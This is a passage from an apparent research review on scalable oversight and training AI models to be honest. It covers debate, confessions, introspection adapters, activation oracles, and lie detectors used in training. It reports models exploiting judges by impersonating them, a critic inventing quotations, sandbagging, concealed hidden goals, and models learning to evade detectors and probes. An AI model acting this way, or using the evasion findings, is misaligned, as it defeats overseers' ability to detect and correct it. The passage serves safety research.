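The best evidence that debate helps judges find the right answer comes from experiments in which debaters could read a text that was hidden from the judge. Michael and colleagues found that judges were more accurate when the debaters were more skilled, but less accurate with more skilled advisers in consultancy, where a single adviser argues for one answer. Khan and colleagues found that optimising model debaters to be persuasive made judges more accurate.

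In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) went further and trained the debaters, again on passages hidden from the judge. The original model won 31 per cent of its rounds against other versions, while the fully trained one won 67 per cent, and a model judge's accuracy also rose. Training an adviser for consultancy raised the share of rounds in which the judge accepted its answer from 36 to 50 per cent, without a matching gain in accuracy.

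A debater's win rate can't establish this unless the judge's accuracy rises too. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) explains that experimenters usually have each debater argue both sides and average the results. A high win rate then means that the debater is skilled, including at defending false answers.

*A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) proposes a direct measure of the incentive to be truthful. Let p be the probability that the judge gives the true answer after hearing the model argue for it, and q the probability that she gives the false answer after hearing the model argue for the false one. The model's advantage from arguing for the truth is ln p − ln q.

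| Adviser | p | q | Advantage from arguing for the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpersuasive | 0.70 | 0.35 | 0.69 |
| Persuasive | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.12 |

Suppose both advisers in this invented example happen to argue for the truth. The persuasive one looks better, because the judge gives the true answer a probability of 0.90 after hearing him and 0.70 after hearing the other. But he has much less reason to stay truthful, since he could have convinced her of the false answer almost as easily. A test that uses only cooperative models would not detect this weaker incentive.

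For larger gaps, the evidence comes mostly from extrapolation. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) rate systems on the Elo scale used in chess, where a lead of 400 points normally means scoring about ten points out of eleven. With a 400-point gap in general ability, they estimate that oversight succeeds 51.7 per cent of the time in debate. Success rates were much lower in the other three games, including 10.0 per cent for finding hidden flaws planted in code. All the rates fell further for stronger systems.

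### Training models on debate

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash model on mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. The judge could see each problem and solve about two-thirds of them unaided. The Flash model played two roles, writing a solution as "Alice" and criticising it as "Bob". The judge then voted eight times on whether Alice's final answer was right. Alice's reward was the share of votes in her favour, and Bob's was the remaining share.

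| What set the reward | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| The judge, after reading only the solution | 72.6% |
| The judge, after reading the solution and a critique | 74.7% |
| The correct answers | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45 per cent of the gap between the top and bottom rows. The two-point difference is small, and Kenton and colleagues say their statistics overstate the certainty because they treat repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

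Without a critic, Alice's reward kept rising later in training while her accuracy fell, because she had learned to exploit the judge. By 60 per cent of the way through training, almost all her solutions contained text that impersonated the judge or Bob. With a critic, accuracy stayed near its peak. A developer without the correct answers couldn't tell when to stop training, so keeping accuracy stable matters more than the extra two points.

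The critic, Bob, also caused problems. In early trials without a word limit, he won almost every debate by writing long critiques, which the judge favoured. Kenton and colleagues fixed this with limits of 50 to 150 words, although some errors take longer than that to explain. They think debate training will by default lead players to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. They cite concurrent work by Wells and colleagues, which also found that solutions became more accurate while critics learned to win with spurious objections, and that this problem got worse over training.

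Telling Bob to be honest didn't help. His instructions said that his first duty was to the truth and that he should confirm correct solutions, but confirming one reduced his reward. He often conceded early in training but rarely did by the end. When the researchers weakened the judge by stopping it from reasoning at length, Bob invented quotations and falsely claimed that Alice had misread the problem. Adding a rebuttal from Alice made the weakened judge more reliable, although she also started using capital letters and accusations.

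The researchers also used the correct answers to reward Bob for leading the judge to the right verdict. He improved only slowly, even though he could learn to recognise wrong solutions quite well when they rewarded him for that alone. Recognising a wrong solution therefore appears to be a different skill from convincing a weaker judge that it is wrong, and the case for debate requires debaters to have both.

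This is good evidence that debate can keep a training signal useful when the judge is somewhat weaker than the model, but much weaker evidence about honesty outside debate. Alice also improved on problems she hadn't trained on, but these were the same kind of mathematics, and her prompt still included a warning that an opponent would examine the solution. The experiment measured whether her answers were correct, not whether she believed them. The same network, playing Bob, was also learning to raise objections whether or not the solution was sound.

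In a further test, Kenton and colleagues told Alice to give wrong answers, and she learned during training to ignore the instruction. They describe this as a mild test, since a model with a learned tendency to mislead might be harder to change. They leave effects on deception to later work. For the bank, the relevant experiment would be to train a model on debates about flaws that a judge can eventually recognise, then ask it, with no critic present, about a flaw that it knows about but the judge doesn't.

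## Whether honesty trained on checkable cases spreads to uncheckable ones

The engineer at the bank can plant flaws in some code, ask the model about them, and reward honest answers. If honesty then spread to flaws she can't find, the signal that P1 requires would only have to cover the cases she can check. Correct feedback doesn't guarantee that honesty will spread, because an evaluation simulator earns the same reward as an honest model, but it might spread anyway. To find out, researchers train a model to be honest where they can grade its answers, then test it on lies that the training didn't cover.

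### Five kinds of lie

In Anthropic's study from November 2025, Wang and colleagues tested honesty training on Claude models in five settings where they often lied.

| Setting | The lie | Evidence that the model knows better |
|---|---|---|
| Role (from MASK) | Misstates a fact to suit its role, such as campaign staffer | It answers correctly without the role |
| Harmful request | Picks a wrong answer when the user plans to misuse the right one | It picks the right answer when the question is neutral |
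| Password | Gives weak answers to mathematics problems | It does better with the password |
| Cipher | Denies knowing of a coded instruction | It follows the instruction |
| Hidden goal | Denies an aim it acquired in training | It can reveal the aim when researchers write the start of its reply |

To make the hidden-goal model, researchers trained Claude Haiku 3.5 on invented documents about 52 biases in reward models, such as scoring recipes higher when they contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit 47 of these biases and to conceal this. For example, it would put chocolate in unsuitable recipes and make up a reason for including it.

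The honesty training used different material. Wang and colleagues generated about 10,000 prompts that encourage deception, including one that tells a car-repair assistant to play down dangerous faults. They added instructions to be honest, collected Claude's answers, and trained the lying models on those answers. In some examples, the assistant admits to its deceptive instructions when a user asks about them. In others, it has told a driver that grinding brakes are safe, and admits when questioned that this was dishonest. Anyone can check these confessions against the prompt, which describes the deception.

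The average honesty rate across the five settings rose from 27 to 52 per cent. It reached 65 per cent when the researchers added a prompt announcing a mode in which the model writes only honest text. Further training on code, ordinary instructions or web pages had a clearly smaller effect, so the models hadn't simply forgotten their training to lie.

With both the training and the prompt, honesty was near or above 80 per cent in the role, harmful-request and cipher settings. The password model recovered 58 per cent of the performance it showed with its password.

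### Why this is a direct test of the loop

After this training, the model in the cipher setting correctly reported that a coded instruction told it to "treat each moment like high drama". An overseer who couldn't read the cipher would have had no grounds for rewarding that answer over a denial. This suggests that training a model to be honest about a question doesn't require someone who can recognise lies about that question.

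The result also counts against the idea that the model had only learned to admit what its evaluator could see. But the cipher shifts each letter by 19 places, which many people could break. A model that simulates a well-informed evaluator might therefore confess too, so this test is easier than one involving a flaw that no person could find.

Wang and colleagues also tested whether an honest model can be used as a lie detector. They showed transcripts to the honesty-trained model and asked it whether they contained falsehoods. The average AUROC was 0.88, compared with 0.82 for the original models.

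That is a small gain because the original models already recognised most of their lies. Their training had taught them to lie in certain replies, but not to maintain those lies when the same statements appeared elsewhere. Wang and colleagues see this as some evidence that coherent deception doesn't easily arise by default, though they made little effort to build a model that would deceive coherently. Detecting lies like these hardly depended on honesty training. P4 matters when a model maintains its lies in every context, and the study had no such model.

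### The weak result on hidden goals

Honesty improved least in the hidden-goal setting, where the rate was 36 per cent with fine-tuning and 10 per cent with prompting. This setting is the closest of the five to an audit, in which developers question a model about its aims before releasing it. The low score is hard to interpret because the researchers don't know how much the model understands about its own goal, so they don't know what score a fully honest model would get.

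Asking the same question repeatedly worked about as well as fine-tuning here. If each prompted reply independently has a 10 per cent chance of being honest, at least one of four will be honest about 34 per cent of the time. In every setting except the cipher one, four attempts with the best honesty prompt produced at least one honest answer more often than a single attempt by the fine-tuned model. The auditor then has to recognise which of the four is honest. This might be feasible at the bank, because the engineer can check a line of code named in a reply, though she can't check a denial this way.

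Wang and colleagues also tried to give the model a separate "honest-only" voice that would share the model's knowledge but not its habit of lying. They trained the ordinary voice to lie on questions that the honest-only voice answered truthfully. The honest-only voice still sometimes lied, and no version clearly beat ordinary honesty training.

### Confessions with a separate reward

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes another attempt to separate honesty from the rest of a model's training. After the model answers, a system message asks for a second output, called a *confession*. In it, the model lists the instructions its answer should have satisfied, says whether it satisfied each one, and notes anything it was unsure about. A separate reward model scores the confession for accuracy and completeness, and that score has no effect on the reward for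 the main answer. A model that cheats on a programming test therefore keeps any reward it got for cheating, and can get more by admitting it.

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and tested it in unfamiliar situations designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, the model both broke its instructions and failed to confess in 4.4 per cent of cases. That is a share of all cases, not just those where the model misbehaved. If it had misbehaved in 22 per cent of cases, for instance, it would have failed to report a fifth of its misbehaviour.

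Almost all the missed cases involved ambiguous instructions or mistakes that the model hadn't noticed, so they look more like honest mistakes than lies.

### Who judges the confession?

The judge is another model, and it doesn't receive the correct answers. It can therefore be fooled, so training rewards confessions that the judge finds accurate, which may not be honest. In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) accept that their judge is imperfect but argue that admitting the truth will usually still earn more reward. For example, a model might have a 10 per cent chance of solving a hard programming task and a 50 per cent chance of tricking the grader, so it does best by cheating. If it then lies in its confession, it might again have a 50 per cent chance of fooling the judge. But it can instead show exactly how it cheated, and if the judge accepts that evidence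 more than half the time, an honest confession earns more reward than a lie.

In general, the judge must accept a true admission more often than a false claim of compliance. The figures below are invented.

| What the model did | Chance that the judge accepts an admission | Chance that the judge accepts a denial | Better-paid confession |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheated on a test that the judge can inspect | 90% | 50% | Admission |
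| Hid a flaw that the judge can't find but can understand when shown | 90% | 95% | Denial |
| Hid an aim that left no evidence | 40% | 95% | Denial |

The middle row is the bank's problem. Making an admission easy to verify isn't enough, because a denial can also easily fool a judge who has no reason to suspect a flaw. P2 therefore still applies to the confession's reward. Developers have to hope that a habit of confessing, learned on cases like those in the top row, carries over to the other rows.

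One experiment supports the argument for the top row. OpenAI deliberately used a weak judge to reward both answers and confessions on tasks with strict sentence lengths. The model learned to write "(12)" after sentences that were not 12 words long, and the judge often accepted the false count. As the model did this more often, the judge got worse at spotting bad answers. The confessions still became more accurate, and eventually reported nearly every failure. But even a judge that counts poorly can check a sentence once a confession identifies it.

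Barak and colleagues then compared confessions before and after an improved version of the training. The model's confessions changed little when it had behaved well, but when it had misbehaved, it became more likely to say that it had broken a specific instruction and less likely to say only that it was unsure. The model might have become more honest, or it might only have searched more thoroughly for faults. OpenAI's tests encouraged bad behaviour in the main answer, which doesn't necessarily give the model a reason to lie about it afterwards.

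Confessions seemed to get worse on a test of *sandbagging*, or deliberate underperformance, in which the prompt included a warning that developers wouldn't release a model that scored above 50 per cent. In most of the apparent failures, the model admitted that it gave wrong answers but not that it did so to stay below the limit. Barak and colleagues treat these as borderline cases, but the motive may matter more to an engineer than the wrong answers. Barak and colleagues also warn that a model may confess honestly about what the form covers and leave out problems that nobody thought to ask about.

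OpenAI researchers later trained agents to call a reporting tool whenever they covertly misbehaved during a task (Lee, Chen and Korbak, 2026, *Training agents to self-report misbehavior*). Across 15 unfamiliar environments, this cut GPT-4.1's rate of undetected successful attacks from 56 to 6 per cent. Agents trained to report misbehaviour that researchers had told them to commit also reported misbehaviour they hadn't been told to commit, which is closer to what the bank needs.

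### Admitting mistakes about trivia

Honesty trained on a simple task can spread to very different ones. Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, trained GPT-4.1 on 770 short conversations about school-level facts. The model answered wrongly in half of them, and in all of them it then correctly said whether its answer was true.

They tested the trained model on long tasks in which the prompt gave it an objective and told it to keep that objective secret. For example, a travel agent had to book only American Airlines flights, although they cost far more. They scored the model's admissions with *F1*, which combines the share of secret objectives that it admitted with the share of its admissions that were correct. Training raised the score from 0 to 0.98. Further questioning revealed between 28 and 100 per cent of the details, depending on the task, up from none before training. The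 trained model still carried out the secret objectives as often as before.

One variation helps to explain the effect. Li and colleagues trained the model only to admit wrong answers that they had inserted as its own, without training it to produce any. Detection fell sharply on two of the four tasks, and the questioning no longer revealed any details. They suggest that training has more effect where the model would otherwise have been less honest. That would make honesty training depend partly on detection again. The bank's engineer may gain little from planted flaws that her model would have admitted anyway, and she has to recognise its lies to find the cases that need correcting.

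The other variation used difficult questions that the model always got wrong, usually by giving the same wrong answer. When the researchers trained it to call that answer false, which was correct, the improvement in honesty mostly disappeared. When they trained it to call the answer true, which matched its apparent belief, much of the improvement returned. This directly compares training for truth with training for honesty, and honesty spread. The researchers inferred the model's beliefs by asking it the same questions repeatedly, which is reasonable when the model has no motive to lie.

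The training also made the model less obedient to system instructions in general, which is another possible explanation for the confessions, since every one in these tests broke an instruction to keep a secret. When system and user instructions conflicted, the model followed the system's 61 per cent of the time, down from 72. Li and colleagues doubt that this was the main cause, but they recommend tests in which honesty doesn't require disobedience. They also point out that a model may be unable to describe an objective it learned in training rather than read in a prompt.

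### Training models to describe what they have learned

Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, studied objectives acquired through training. They made hundreds of versions of one model, each with a known behaviour, such as playing down fire risks. They then trained a single *adapter*, a small set of extra weights, across all the versions. The adapter makes whichever version it is attached to describe its own behaviour, and the known behaviours supplied the correct answers for training it.

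They tested the adapter on AuditBench, a set of 56 models that a team including some of the same researchers had trained to misbehave and to deny it. An automated investigator with ten guesses per model identified the behaviour 59 per cent of the time with the adapter and 53 per cent with the next-best tool. On a copy of the model that exploits reward-model biases, the adapter revealed 16 of 52 behaviours, compared with two without it. But the model never stated their common aim, which was to get high scores from reward models.

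The adapter also tends to report behaviours from its training examples when it runs on a model that doesn't have them. In a test on two models that hid their abilities, 33 per cent of replies described some kind of deliberate underperformance, but so did 15.8 per cent of replies from models that weren't deliberately underperforming. Training on more categories of behaviour helped up to a point. On a smaller model, going from one category to seven raised correct reports about new behaviours in those categories from 20.5 to 64.4 per cent. On AuditBench, correct reports rose from 1.9 to 10 per cent with five categories, then levelled off.

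The bank may have only one version of its model, with the bad behaviour already in it. Shenoy and colleagues imitated this by training the adapter on a model that already had the behaviour, without teaching the adapter to report it. The model had never admitted the behaviour before, but with the adapter it mentioned the behaviour in 8 to 10 per cent of replies. The figure was 22 to 26 per cent when they added the behaviour after training the adapter.

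### Training models to read activations

An *activation oracle* is a language model that takes another model's activations as input and answers questions about them in ordinary language. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained theirs on about a million examples with known answers. These included questions about instructions in the original prompt, yes/no questions about a text, and requests for the words just before or after the point where the activations came from.

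Karvonen and colleagues then tested the oracles on models that keep secrets. In one test, a model gave hints about a secret word that it would never say. The oracle named the word 21 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for the best earlier method for interpreting activations. For models that obeyed encoded instructions, the figures were 59 and 52 per cent. The oracles had never been trained on activations from models with secrets, so the skill spread to new cases, though the researchers did use known secrets to choose between two wordings of each question.

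An accurate answer doesn't prove that an oracle has read a belief. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) explains that an oracle might reconstruct the surrounding text from the activations and work out the answer from that. In the bank example, the oracle would then be judging the code for itself, and would miss any flaw it couldn't spot unaided. This objection applies less to the secret-word test, because the word doesn't appear in the prompt.

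### Detectors that learned familiar lies

Anthropic's study from August 2026 directly tested whether training on some kinds of lie helps with others, and the results were much less encouraging. Hopkins and colleagues collected about 200,000 labelled examples in 12 settings, including sycophancy, false claims of inability and misleading explanations. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 models on half the types of lie to answer "yes" or "no" when asked whether they had lied, then tested them on the other half.

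The detectors' AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the types of lie used in training, but stayed between 0.70 and 0.75 on new types, barely better than asking an untrained model with a good prompt. Combining more types in training didn't help, and most of the gain on familiar lies came within the first 400 examples. Detectors trained on claims of inability at one task did well on pretended weakness at chess, while those trained on factual lies did badly on role-play. Surface similarity predicted success better than the researchers' categories of lie did.

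They offer three explanations:

- *The model may not know why it gave its answer.* In one setting, a star marked the correct option in the examples, and then a wrong option in the test question. The model chose the starred option and explained its choice without mentioning the star. If it had no access to the star's influence, it wasn't hiding anything.
- *Some of the lies may be reflexes.* A model with little confidence in its answer may agree with a user out of habit. In the setting where models judged statements presented as their own, 46 per cent of the labels proved unstable when GPT-5 reviewed them.
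- *The prompt may change what the model believes.* A detector trained on supposed lies told in a role might learn only to notice the role.

All three suggest that many of the labelled lies weren't lies, which fits with a review that changed about a quarter of all the labels. The failure therefore shows only that a detector can score 0.95 on familiar cases without having learned what real lies have in common, not that they have nothing in common. An engineer who tested her detector only on planted flaws could likewise mistake a high score for evidence that it detects real ones.

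Larger models needed less help to recognise lies. With a simple prompt and no fine-tuning, Qwen3-235B did so with an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99. Models of all sizes did better when asked whether "the AI" had lied than when asked whether "you" had. Perhaps a model playing a role avoids admitting to a lie because that would break character.

### A disposition to honesty, or a set of formats?

A model with a general disposition to honesty would report its beliefs whatever the subject and however someone asked, whereas a model that had learned only the format of its training examples would confess when a conversation looked like them. In the two Anthropic studies, Wang and colleagues trained models to give honest answers, while Hopkins and colleagues trained them to classify answers. This difference may explain why the results seem to conflict. The confession examples trained a model to say something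 it could already recognise as true, but the classification examples sometimes required a fact about its own decision that it may not have been able to find.

Similar prompt formats also explain part of the success. The car-repair prompts closely resemble the role-play prompts from MASK, so progress on them is weak evidence of a general disposition to be honest. Training on confessions of deceptive instructions worked better for drawing out honest answers, while training on confessions of earlier lies worked better for detecting lies.

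The cipher result and the trivia experiment are harder to explain this way. The car-repair examples contain nothing that looks like a coded message, and questions about school science don't look like a travel agent's secret orders. The comparison between believed and correct admissions is the best evidence for a disposition, because the two versions had the same format and differed in whether the admissions matched the model's beliefs. Together, the results are evidence of a real but partial tendency to report what the model knows, which weakens as the knowledge becomes less like a fact in the prompt and more like one of the model's own aims.

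P1's gap is therefore a way out of the circle for some questions, but the engineer can't tell whether hers is one of them. Suppose she again starts with a 20 per cent suspicion that the model knows of a flaw, and that the honesty-trained version never reports a flaw it doesn't believe exists. If it answers "no", her remaining suspicion depends on how often it would admit a flaw it knew about.

| Chance that the model admits a known flaw | Her suspicion after a "no" |
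|---|---|
| 80%, roughly the rate in the cipher setting | 5% |
| 36%, the rate for hidden goals with fine-tuning | 14% |
| 0% | 20% |

She can plant flaws to measure how often the model admits flaws that somebody at the bank knows about. To find the rate for flaws that nobody there can find, she would need examples of the model hiding them.

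## Using a lie detector during training

An engineer with an imperfect lie detector could use it to penalise the lies that other honesty training misses. But her model might learn to evade the detector instead of telling the truth. She would then have a dishonest model and a detector that no longer works on it. In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Chris Cundy and Adam Gleave of FAR.AI tested how often this happens.

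### Sending suspicious answers to an expert

Their scheme is for lies that an expert could recognise but that are expensive to check. Cundy (2025), in *Peril and Potentials of Training with Lie Detectors*, says that going through one coding agent's transcript in detail could cost thousands of dollars. The scheme saves the experts' time in four steps:

1. Experts label a small set of replies as truthful or deceptive.
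2. Researchers fit a linear probe to the model's activations on those replies.
3. The probe scores a much larger collection. Replies above a threshold go to an expert, and the rest go to a cheap labeller who is easier to fool.
4. The labellers' preferences between replies become the data for preference learning.

To test it, Cundy and Gleave generated 65,000 conversations in which an assistant knows several facts, at least one of them awkward. In one conversation, an app has recommended unsuitable content to children, and the finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened. There are two prepared replies, one admitting the incident and one denying it. The researchers used 5 per cent of the conversations to build the probe.

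The simulated labellers used fixed rewards: 2 for an undetected lie, 1 for the truth and −1 for a detected lie. The cheap labeller prefers a lie to the truth, as a customer might prefer to hear that a task is finished when it isn't. Under the usual formula for preferences, an undetected lie is preferred to the truth about 73 per cent of the time, and a detected lie about 12 per cent of the time. The detector affects only these labels. Unlike the reward for confessions, this scheme changes the reward for the answer itself.

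### Why catching a third of the lies is not enough

If the detector catches a share p of lies, the average reward for lying is

2(1 − p) − p = 2 − 3p

A truthful reply gets a reward of 1, so lying has a lower expected reward than telling the truth once p is above one third. False alarms don't affect this threshold, because an expert gives a truthful reply its full reward even if the detector flagged it.

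At a true positive rate of 80 per cent, lying earns −0.4 on average. Random checks would be much less efficient if lies were rare. Suppose one reply in ten is a lie. In one of Cundy and Gleave's calculations, the scheme then needs 18,000 expert labels for 120,000 replies, including those used to build the probe. The same number of random checks would catch only 15 per cent of lies, so lying would earn 2 − 0.45, or 1.55, and would still pay. (The paper gives 1.475.)

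These averages hold only if the model can't shift towards the lies the detector tends to miss. The invented figures below show what happens if it can.

| Kind of lie | Share of lies before training | Share flagged | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 80% | 95% | −0.85 |
| Rare | 20% | 20% | 1.40 |
| Both together | 100% | 80% | −0.40 |

The detector catches 80 per cent of lies overall, so a model that lied at random would get less reward than an honest one. But a model that told only the rare kind of lie that the detector tends to miss would get more reward than an honest one.

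A more sensitive detector makes this incentive harder to learn, though it doesn't remove it. The preference data contained 58,500 pairs, each with one lie. A detector that catches 60 per cent of lies leaves 23,400 unflagged, while one that catches 99 per cent leaves 585. Cundy and Gleave think the reward model can't learn from so few examples what distinguishes the lies the detector misses. When they trained it on the exact rewards instead of the labellers' choices, it learned the difference more easily, and the detector had to be more sensitive before training produced honest models. A more capable reward model might likewise need fewer examples.

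### Sensitivity, exploration and staying close to the start

The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B with two algorithms. In *on-policy* training, the model writes several replies to each prompt and learns from their scores, so it can try out different lies and repeat the successful ones. In *off-policy* training, it learns from the prepared pairs and never tries anything of its own. Three of the trained models gave these results on 100 test prompts:

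| Training | Lies the detector caught during labelling | Replies that were lies after training |
|---|---|---|
| On-policy | 57% | 93% |
| On-policy | 95% | 8% |
| Off-policy | 82% | 15% |

According to *Avoiding AI Deception*, on-policy models lied less than 25 per cent of the time when the detector caught more than 80 per cent of lies, but more than 85 per cent of the time when it caught 60 to 70 per cent. Off-policy models lied less than 25 per cent of the time at realistic detection rates, and never more than 65 per cent of the time.

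The most dishonest model in the table had learned to keep the detector's scores for almost all its replies below the threshold used in training, but many of those replies still scored well above truthful ones. A lower threshold would have caught them but also caused more false alarms.

The third factor is a penalty for departing from the starting model. For each reply y, the training program subtracts

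β ln[π(y)/π₀(y)]

from the reward. Here π(y) is the probability that the model now gives the reply, π₀(y) is the probability that it gave the reply at the start, and β sets the strength of the penalty. With a detector that caught about 68 per cent of lies, raising β from 0 to 0.5 reduced the share of lies from a peak of 95 per cent to as little as 25 per cent. When the detector caught about 90 per cent, the penalty made much less difference.

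### The penalty assumes a fairly honest model

Penalising a model for moving away from its starting point helps only if it was mostly honest to begin with. Suppose the model gets a reward of 1 for telling the truth and 2 for a lie that the detector misses. Under this penalty, the best policy multiplies the starting odds of lying by e^(1/β). If β is 0.5, the odds rise by a factor of about 7.4. A model that started by lying 5 per cent of the time would end up lying 28 per cent of the time, and one that started at 50 per cent would reach 88 per cent.

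When β is 0.1, as in most of the 2025 experiments, the factor is about 22,000, and both models would lie almost every time. The penalty alone therefore can't explain the honest results at that setting. Those results fit Cundy and Gleave's suggestion that a sensitive detector left the reward model too few undetected lies to learn from.

The Llama model's developer had already trained it to be honest. Before the experiment, it lied in 22 per cent of its replies, typically when, according to the prompt, someone was forcing it to lie, or when the lie was harmless. Cundy and Gleave warn that the results might differ for a model without this earlier honesty training. Training with the lie detector therefore built on honesty that the model already had, which fits the "mutual need" reading of the circular argument.

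### Larger models lie less, but borrowed detectors raise false alarms

Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, repeated the on-policy experiment with Llama models of 1 to 405 billion parameters. They adjusted the penalty during training so that every model moved about equally far from its starting point. With a detector that caught 99 per cent of lies during labelling, undetected lies made up 34 per cent of the smallest model's replies and 14 per cent of the largest's. Qwen models showed a similar but noisier trend. For Llama, the decline with model size was robust only when the detector caught at least 80 per cent of lies.

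The detector was only partly responsible for this result. Larger models lied less before reinforcement learning began, and in most of the experiments this affected the final rate of lying about as much as the reward model's preference for undetected lies did. Larger reward models were *better* at expressing that preference, at least with less sensitive detectors.

Even 14 per cent is a lot of undetected lying, although the measure may overstate how much the detector used in training missed. The researchers counted a lie as undetected if its score was below 0.999. In the 2025 experiments that threshold caught about 80 per cent of lies, so a detector set to catch 99 per cent would probably have flagged some of the lies counted as undetected.

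The scheme became much less practical when the detector came from other data. Hollinsworth and colleagues report these false positive rates for detectors set to catch 90 per cent of lies:

| Source of the detector's examples | Honest Llama replies flagged | Honest Qwen replies flagged |
|---|---|---|
| The same collection of conversations | 0.3% | 1.9% |
| MASK | 3.7% | 43% to 67% |
| Simple true and false facts | 14% | not given |

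The borrowed detectors kept undetected lying about as low as the original detector did. But they would send at least 43,000 of every 100,000 honest Qwen replies to an expert, compared with 1,900 for the original. Even a detector trained on the same conversations, but with replies written by other models, flagged more than half of the truthful replies that the 8-billion-parameter Llama model wrote itself when set to high sensitivity.

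A cheaper version drops the expert review and gives every flagged reply a reward of −1. With a false positive rate of f, a truthful reply earns 1 − 2f on average, which is more than a lie earns if 3p − 2f is above 1. At a true positive rate of 90 per cent, honesty earns more until the detector flags 85 per cent of truthful replies, again assuming that the model can't choose which lies to tell. In the experiments, this version usually did about as well as the original when the detector was sensitive. However, it penalises truthful replies that resemble lies, and the researchers didn't measure how the training affected the models' other abilities.

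### The lies that nobody requested

Most of the lies that Llama models wrote for the 2026 study came from prompts with an added instruction to deceive. Hollinsworth and colleagues also looked at lies the models told without that instruction. At its normal threshold, the detector flagged only 9 per cent of these lies from the 8-billion-parameter model and 2 per cent from the 70-billion-parameter model. At those rates, lying would earn average rewards of 1.73 and 1.94 under the formula, compared with 1 for honesty.

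These replies may be poor examples of lies, as may those in many detector datasets. Several disclosed the damaging fact almost as plainly as the truthful version did, and misled mainly through what they emphasised or left out. There were also only 271 of them for the smaller model and 122 for the larger. Still, a detector with near-perfect results on requested lies can miss almost all of the unrequested ones, and an engineer who tests it only on requested lies would not discover this.

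The researchers list other gaps between their setup and real training. They simulated the labellers, always paired a lie with a truth, and ran few experiments on the largest model. They didn't test models that reason at length before answering. Every lie also contradicted something in the conversation, so another model could have caught it by reading the text.

That last limit matters most at the bank. The scheme lets a few experts cover more replies, but somebody must be able to recognise the lies used to build the detector. Rejecting flagged replies without review means that later labelling doesn't need an expert, but this first step still does. If no expert can find the flaw, the engineer has to rely on a detector built from other lies, and P4 still applies.

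### Training directly on a probe

Neither FAR.AI study gives the model the probe's score as a reward. In a more direct method, the training program calculates how each parameter affects the score and changes the parameters to lower it. This should make the probe easier to evade, because the calculation shows exactly which changes in the activations lower the score.

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), by researchers in Zurich and Tübingen, compares two versions of this method. Models soon learned to satisfy a fixed probe while keeping the unwanted behaviour, but their behaviour improved when the researchers updated the probe after every change to the model. In the honesty experiment, they used examples of instructed lies to train Qwen3-14B, and its honesty on 100 MASK prompts rose. After training, a new probe separated honest from dishonest examples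 about as well as one fitted to the original model.

This is encouraging, but the new probe again needed labelled examples, so the test doesn't rule out that some lies had become harder to detect. In a parallel experiment on harmful requests, the trained models rarely refused. They often reinterpreted a dangerous request as a harmless one and answered that instead. Training with an honesty probe might similarly encourage what *Truthful AI* called a strategic delusion, in which the model believes its own false answer.

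How the probe's score is used in training may therefore matter as much as whether it is used. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) cites a finding that a probe fitted before training stays largely reliable even if its score affects the reward, as long as training doesn't backpropagate through the probe.

### Should detectors stay out of training?

Matt MacDermott argues for keeping detectors out of training in his 2025 post *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*. Suppose only 10 per cent of a developer's training methods produce an aligned model, meaning one with the aims the developer intended. A test passes 90 per cent of aligned models and 10 per cent of misaligned ones, but a small change to a misaligned model is enough to make it pass.

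If the developer penalises models for failing the test, misaligned ones will probably learn to pass it, and the chance that a passing model is aligned stays near 10 per cent. If she instead trains without the test, discards any model that fails and tries another method, that chance becomes

(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 0.5

MacDermott compares this to finding a French speaker by asking strangers to translate a sentence. The test works if it is a surprise, but not if you advertise the sentence on a poster and offer a large prize, because anyone can then look up the translation.

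Only 18 per cent of models would pass, so a developer who discards the rest would need five or six full training runs on average. Discarding models also can't help if all her training methods fail for the same reason. MacDermott accepts that if only 1 per cent of models were aligned, and aligned models were only twice as likely to pass as the others, a model that passed would have only about a 2 per cent chance of being aligned.

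In *It is reasonable to research how to use model internals in training* (2026), Neel Nanda argues for studying the use of detectors in training. All training rewards an imperfect stand-in for what developers want, and he sees no fundamental reason to accept this when training on a model's behaviour but not when training on its internals. Some goals, such as doing the right thing for the right reason, may be easier to specify using internals. He also doubts that researchers have much to lose yet by training against lie detectors, since he knows of none he trusts.

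One reply to his post is that when developers train a model on its behaviour, they can check the result by examining its reasoning and then its activations. If they also train on the activations and the bad behaviour disappears, they may have no other way to tell whether the model has improved or only hidden the problem. Nanda answers that interpretability includes more than one tool, so training that defeats one kind of probe might leave others working. But he worries that repeatedly refitting a probe during training could remove whatever makes a model easy to probe. There was no such loss in the Zurich and Tübingen experiment, though a longer training run would put more pressure on the model.

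The disagreement is largely about facts that nobody has established. At a FAR.AI workshop in February 2026, about 25 researchers discussed standards for evaluating detectors. *What We Learned at the FAR.AI Deception Workshop* (2026) reports that they considered robustness to training important but thought it too early to expect every new method to be tested for it.

The two positions are compatible if a developer has more than one detector. Cundy and Gleave recommend keeping some monitoring separate from training to check whether the model has adapted. The bank's engineer could train with one detector and reserve another that works differently. If the second detector still flagged the model's denials, she would have reason to suspect that the model had learned to evade the first. If it flagged nothing, the model might have become honest, or it might have learned to lie without triggering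 either detector.
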